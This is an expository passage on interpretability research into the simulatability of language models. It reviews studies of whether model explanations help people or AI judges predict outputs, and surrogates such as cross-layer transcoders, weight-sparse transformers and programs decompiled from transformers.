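An auditor can avoid some of this by narrowing the task. If the bank always uses the same prompt, fills in three facts about the applicant and accepts only "approve" or "refuse", she can fit a small decision tree to the answers. But the tree describes how the model behaves only with that prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that adding a harmless phrase such as "Please answer this question" can make a model's predictions worse. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. If a model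 approves an applicant on 70% of runs, even someone who knows everything about the model can predict a single run correctly only 70% of the time.

Researchers have adapted both simulation and surrogates to large language models. In simulation, a person or another AI reads an explanation and tries to predict the model's answers, instead of calculating them by hand. The surrogate is a more readable network or a short program instead of a tree, and it usually stands in for the model on one narrow task.

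### Predicting answers from an explanation

Hase and Bansal ran forward and counterfactual simulation tests on models that classify texts and tables. People predicted a model's outputs with and without explanations, and the difference in accuracy measured how much the explanations helped. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation: LIME's list of feature weights, Anchor's condition under which the model nearly always gives the same output, a series of changes that would alter the output, a comparison with similar past cases (prototypes), and a combination of all four. LIME clearly helped only on tables, prototypes clearly helped only in counterfactual simulation, and the other three didn't clearly help. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

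Those models chose from a short list of labels. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues extended counterfactual simulation to language models that explain their own answers in words:

1. The model receives a question and produces an answer and an explanation.
2. A person reads them and forms a mental model of how the language model answers.
3. For a new question, the person writes down the answer they expect from the model, or marks the question as "unsimulatable" if they can't infer one.
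4. The researchers compare the person's predictions with the model's real answers.

An explanation is precise if the predictions people draw from it are correct, and general if it lets them predict answers to questions unlike the original. In one example, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives the explanation that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. A reader can't tell from this whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

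### When models explain themselves

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested 28 volunteers on yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. Each of the 50 questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote some follow-ups freely, while others came from controlled changes such as replacing a word or adding a background fact.

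With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people much more confident but little more accurate, as citations did for the physicians in the previous section.

Participants' comments help explain the mixed results. Explanations helped when they included a rule that also answered the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free lunches to eligible students, so a participant inferred that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled people. One participant had made a correct prediction but changed it after reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, which led the participant to expect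 GPT-4 to call police work dangerous.

AI judges gained far more from the explanations. On average, a weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. But on one type of follow-up, the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than guessing. This is presumably because it could decline to answer, so some of its improvement may come from answering more often. Hong and Roth also compared an AI judge's predictions with people's on the same questions and found that they agreed about 60% of the time, whereas random guesses would agree 50% of the time.

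A month later, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published a larger test that used only AI predictors. They turned seven tables of data into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and collected answers and explanations from 18 language models. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

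gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they cut its errors by a third, so the gain is 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. It averaged 43% for cases about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved, though a reader who relied on that principle would have predicted that it would stay on course.

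Randomness in the answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, while a perfect predictor, who always gave the model's most likely answer, would have gained 78%.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation contains information specific to that model by replacing it with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped predictors more in all five model families, with a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger, which is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors wasn't specific to the model they were predicting.

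### Quoted evidence and written reasoning

Hong and Roth's second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), compared feature attributions with self-generated rationales. A program outside the model produces the feature attributions by altering parts of the input, measuring how the answer changes, and putting the most influential parts into a sentence template. The model writes the rationales itself, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification afterwards.

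Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions on the same passage, an AI judge received a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other. The table shows how much each type of explanation increased the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly, averaged over the three models.

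| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten by an AI | +2.1 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 |

The judge did much better when the attributions were presented in a fixed sentence that quoted the passage than when an AI wrote up the same evidence more fluently. Single words were useless, probably because they had lost their context.

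The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit again depended little on which model the judge was predicting. Reasoning from Llama-3 increased the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama-3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. In both examples the paper quotes, the reasoning also discusses the fact that the follow-up question asks about. So the judge may have improved partly because the reasoning helped it answer the question, not because the reasoning revealed how the model answers questions.

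### AI simulators that solve the task themselves

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, examined this problem. It repeated and extended ConSim, a 2025 test in which a language model, the simulator, predicts the outputs of a text classifier. The classifiers identify, for example, a person's profession from a biography or the emotion in a comment. The simulator sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with explanations, and then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts and wrong on the other half.

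Because of this balance, a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. But simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. To score 0.7, a simulator that matches every correct output must also match 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably the classifier often goes wrong on texts that would mislead other models too, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like an ordinary doctor's.

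Explanations added little to these scores. The researchers tried lists of concepts, influential words and written rationales, with four simulators of up to 15 billion parameters. For three of the simulators, the average gains were small compared with the variation between runs. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The first description is clearly better, but both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered its score.

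The researchers suggest that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and change few answers when they get an explanation. In support of this, explanations helped most on easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without help. But the results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations, and larger models or models that reason before answering might behave differently.

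To guard against this shortcut, ConSim hides the class names, so the simulator has to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1" instead of "surgeon" or "dentist". Slack and colleagues named features with letters for a similar reason. But Poché and colleagues found that hiding the names creates another shortcut. They tested an explanation that only names the predicted class, so the simulator learns that Class_0 goes with the concept "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real method in every version of the test with hidden names. Once the simulator knew which label meant which profession, it could solve the task itself again. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "operates on patients" reveals "surgeon" almost as well.

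Poché and colleagues recommend several changes to such tests:

- **Include more of the classifier's errors.** If 80% of the test cases are errors, a simulator that always gives the true answer scores only 0.2.
- **Add an explanation that only leaks the labels.** If a method can't beat it, a high score may reflect leaked labels.
- **Choose new or difficult tasks**, which simulators can't easily solve from what they learned in training.
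- **Use several simulators**, preferably better ones, and report each one's results separately.
- **Repeat the test enough times** for stable estimates, and report the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance.

The studies by Hong and Roth and by Mayne and colleagues avoid part of the problem, because they compare each predictor with and without explanations. A predictor that solves the task equally well both times shows no gain. But this comparison doesn't help if the explanation makes the task itself easier. Both groups also used a better check, which was to swap in another model's explanation.

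### Replacing part of a network with readable features

Researchers who want a readable stand-in for a language model usually start from its internal parts. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated concepts.

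Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of models built by the AI company Anthropic. They trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the start of an acronym. The training minimises

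Σ (transcoder's output − MLP's output)² + λ × (penalty on active features)

where the sum covers all layers. The penalty does the same job as a charge for extra leaves in a decision tree. The attention steps stay as they were, so this is a replacement for only part of the model.

The researchers measured fidelity by how often the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, they matched 50% of the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable. A person can't run either replacement, because each still has all of the original's attention steps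 and an enormous number of features.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact version to study a single prompt. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, this "local replacement model" adds back the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and holds the attention patterns fixed. It gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only for that prompt, because the corrections come from the original's run on it. Since the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the features capture what the model does.

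The result is an attribution graph, which shows how features contribute to each other and to the output. For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote a letter, and together they activate a feature for writing "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. After the researchers remove the less important ones, hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. In one example, a graph with 55 nodes had a completeness score of 0.70 and one with 236 nodes scored 0.87, where 1 would mean the graph left nothing unexplained.

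A person can use the graph to predict what will happen if they suppress a feature in the original model, but not to predict an output, because researchers can draw the graph only after the model has produced that output. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded similarly, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore treats a graph as a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model. It also points out that each graph takes a lot of human work, while people use production models billions of times a day.

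The replacement may also compute the same output differently. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven steps among features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version merged them into one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that merging makes the graph easier to read but is unfaithful if the original model does go through the steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, studies the problem in a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder matched the model's outputs but replaced a computation with several steps with a sum of one-step computations, a change that could reduce the penalty on active features.

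### Networks trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead made the model itself easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

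They then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could perform a given task by itself. For each of 20 tasks, all with two possible next tokens, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average values while keeping the loss at or below 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

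The circuit that closes a quotation in Python has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can easily work through this circuit by hand, but anyone who knows Python could predict the output without it.

A second circuit is a better test because it let the researchers predict mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting open brackets, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. With two open brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both, but with two in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05 and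 it closes only one. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a simple list twice. The full model made both mistakes, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

Here people succeeded at counterfactual simulation by using a model's actual workings. But this covers one narrow task, and the researchers needed about a day's work for each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. The whole model is still far too large for a person to run. With 10 million non-zero weights, one token would take nearly four months of nonstop work at one multiplication per second. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary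 models. This is a step towards decomposability rather than simulatability.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. As an alternative, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They describe these results as preliminary and suggest using the method on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too much computing power.

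### Extracting a program

A circuit often applies only to inputs of a certain length or form, while a short program can apply to inputs of any length. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers with one to four layers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer, such as selecting certain earlier tokens and combining information from them.

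The method first translates the whole transformer into a program. The translation is exact if a simpler formula can replace one of the transformer's scaling steps, but the program is enormous. The method then removes every part it can without changing the outputs too much, and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the same token". A four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the method cut to three. The short program counts how often each character occurs and outputs the one with the highest count.

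To measure fidelity, the researchers ran the program and the transformer on the same inputs and counted a match only if the two agreed on every token they had to predict. They accepted a program if it matched on at least 90% of inputs. This threshold is strict because, if an output has 20 tokens and errors are independent, the program must agree with the transformer on about 99.5% of individual tokens to reach it.

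A person can run many of these programs by hand. The sorting program repeatedly writes the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written, and stops when there is none. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, 9, 10 and 15. A reader who knows this procedure can predict the transformer's output for a new list, and should be right at least nine times out of ten on lists like those in the test.

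The method worked only on transformers that had learned a general procedure. The researchers trained them on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, some transformers worked on the longer inputs, and the method could extract programs from them. The method failed on the other three tasks. Among 17 artificial languages, it succeeded on nine of the 14 where the transformer could handle longer inputs and on none of the other three. Transformers that rely on a collection of shortcuts may not have a short program that the method could extract.

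Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to reproduce a whole language model, because the training text is so varied. However, short programs might reproduce parts of one. The program they extracted for copying a string finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that came after it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism in real language models.

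### When another AI does the predicting

Researchers increasingly expect AI to read explanations as well as predict from them. Gao and colleagues think people may need automated help to understand larger circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues remark that it may one day be enough for features to be interpretable to an AI.

If any AI can count as the reader, though, every model is simulatable. A second copy of a language model predicts the first as well as anything can, and a student network trained on its outputs may come close, but neither helps anyone understand the model better. Lipton's definition avoids this problem because it requires a human, with limited time and memory. An AI simulator needs limits too, and must at least make its predictions from the explanation. The critique by Poché and colleagues shows how hard that is to enforce.

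Even in a well-designed test, a simulator's success shows only that the explanation contains useful information. People may still be unable to use that information. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped the AI judges far more than they helped people. The explanation may also fail to describe how the model works. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats an explanation's usefulness and its faithfulness to the model's computation as separate qualities that need separate tests.

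As with surrogates, accurate predictions are enough for someone who needs a forecast, but not for someone contesting a decision. If a second AI tells a customer that the model would have accepted her request with different wording, she has to trust that AI as well, unless she can try the new wording herself.

An AI can also do the searching and leave the result for a person to check. Huang and colleagues' software cut 16 million lines to three, which nobody could do by hand. But a reader can run the three lines on a string she chooses, write down the answer, and then see whether the transformer gives the same one.
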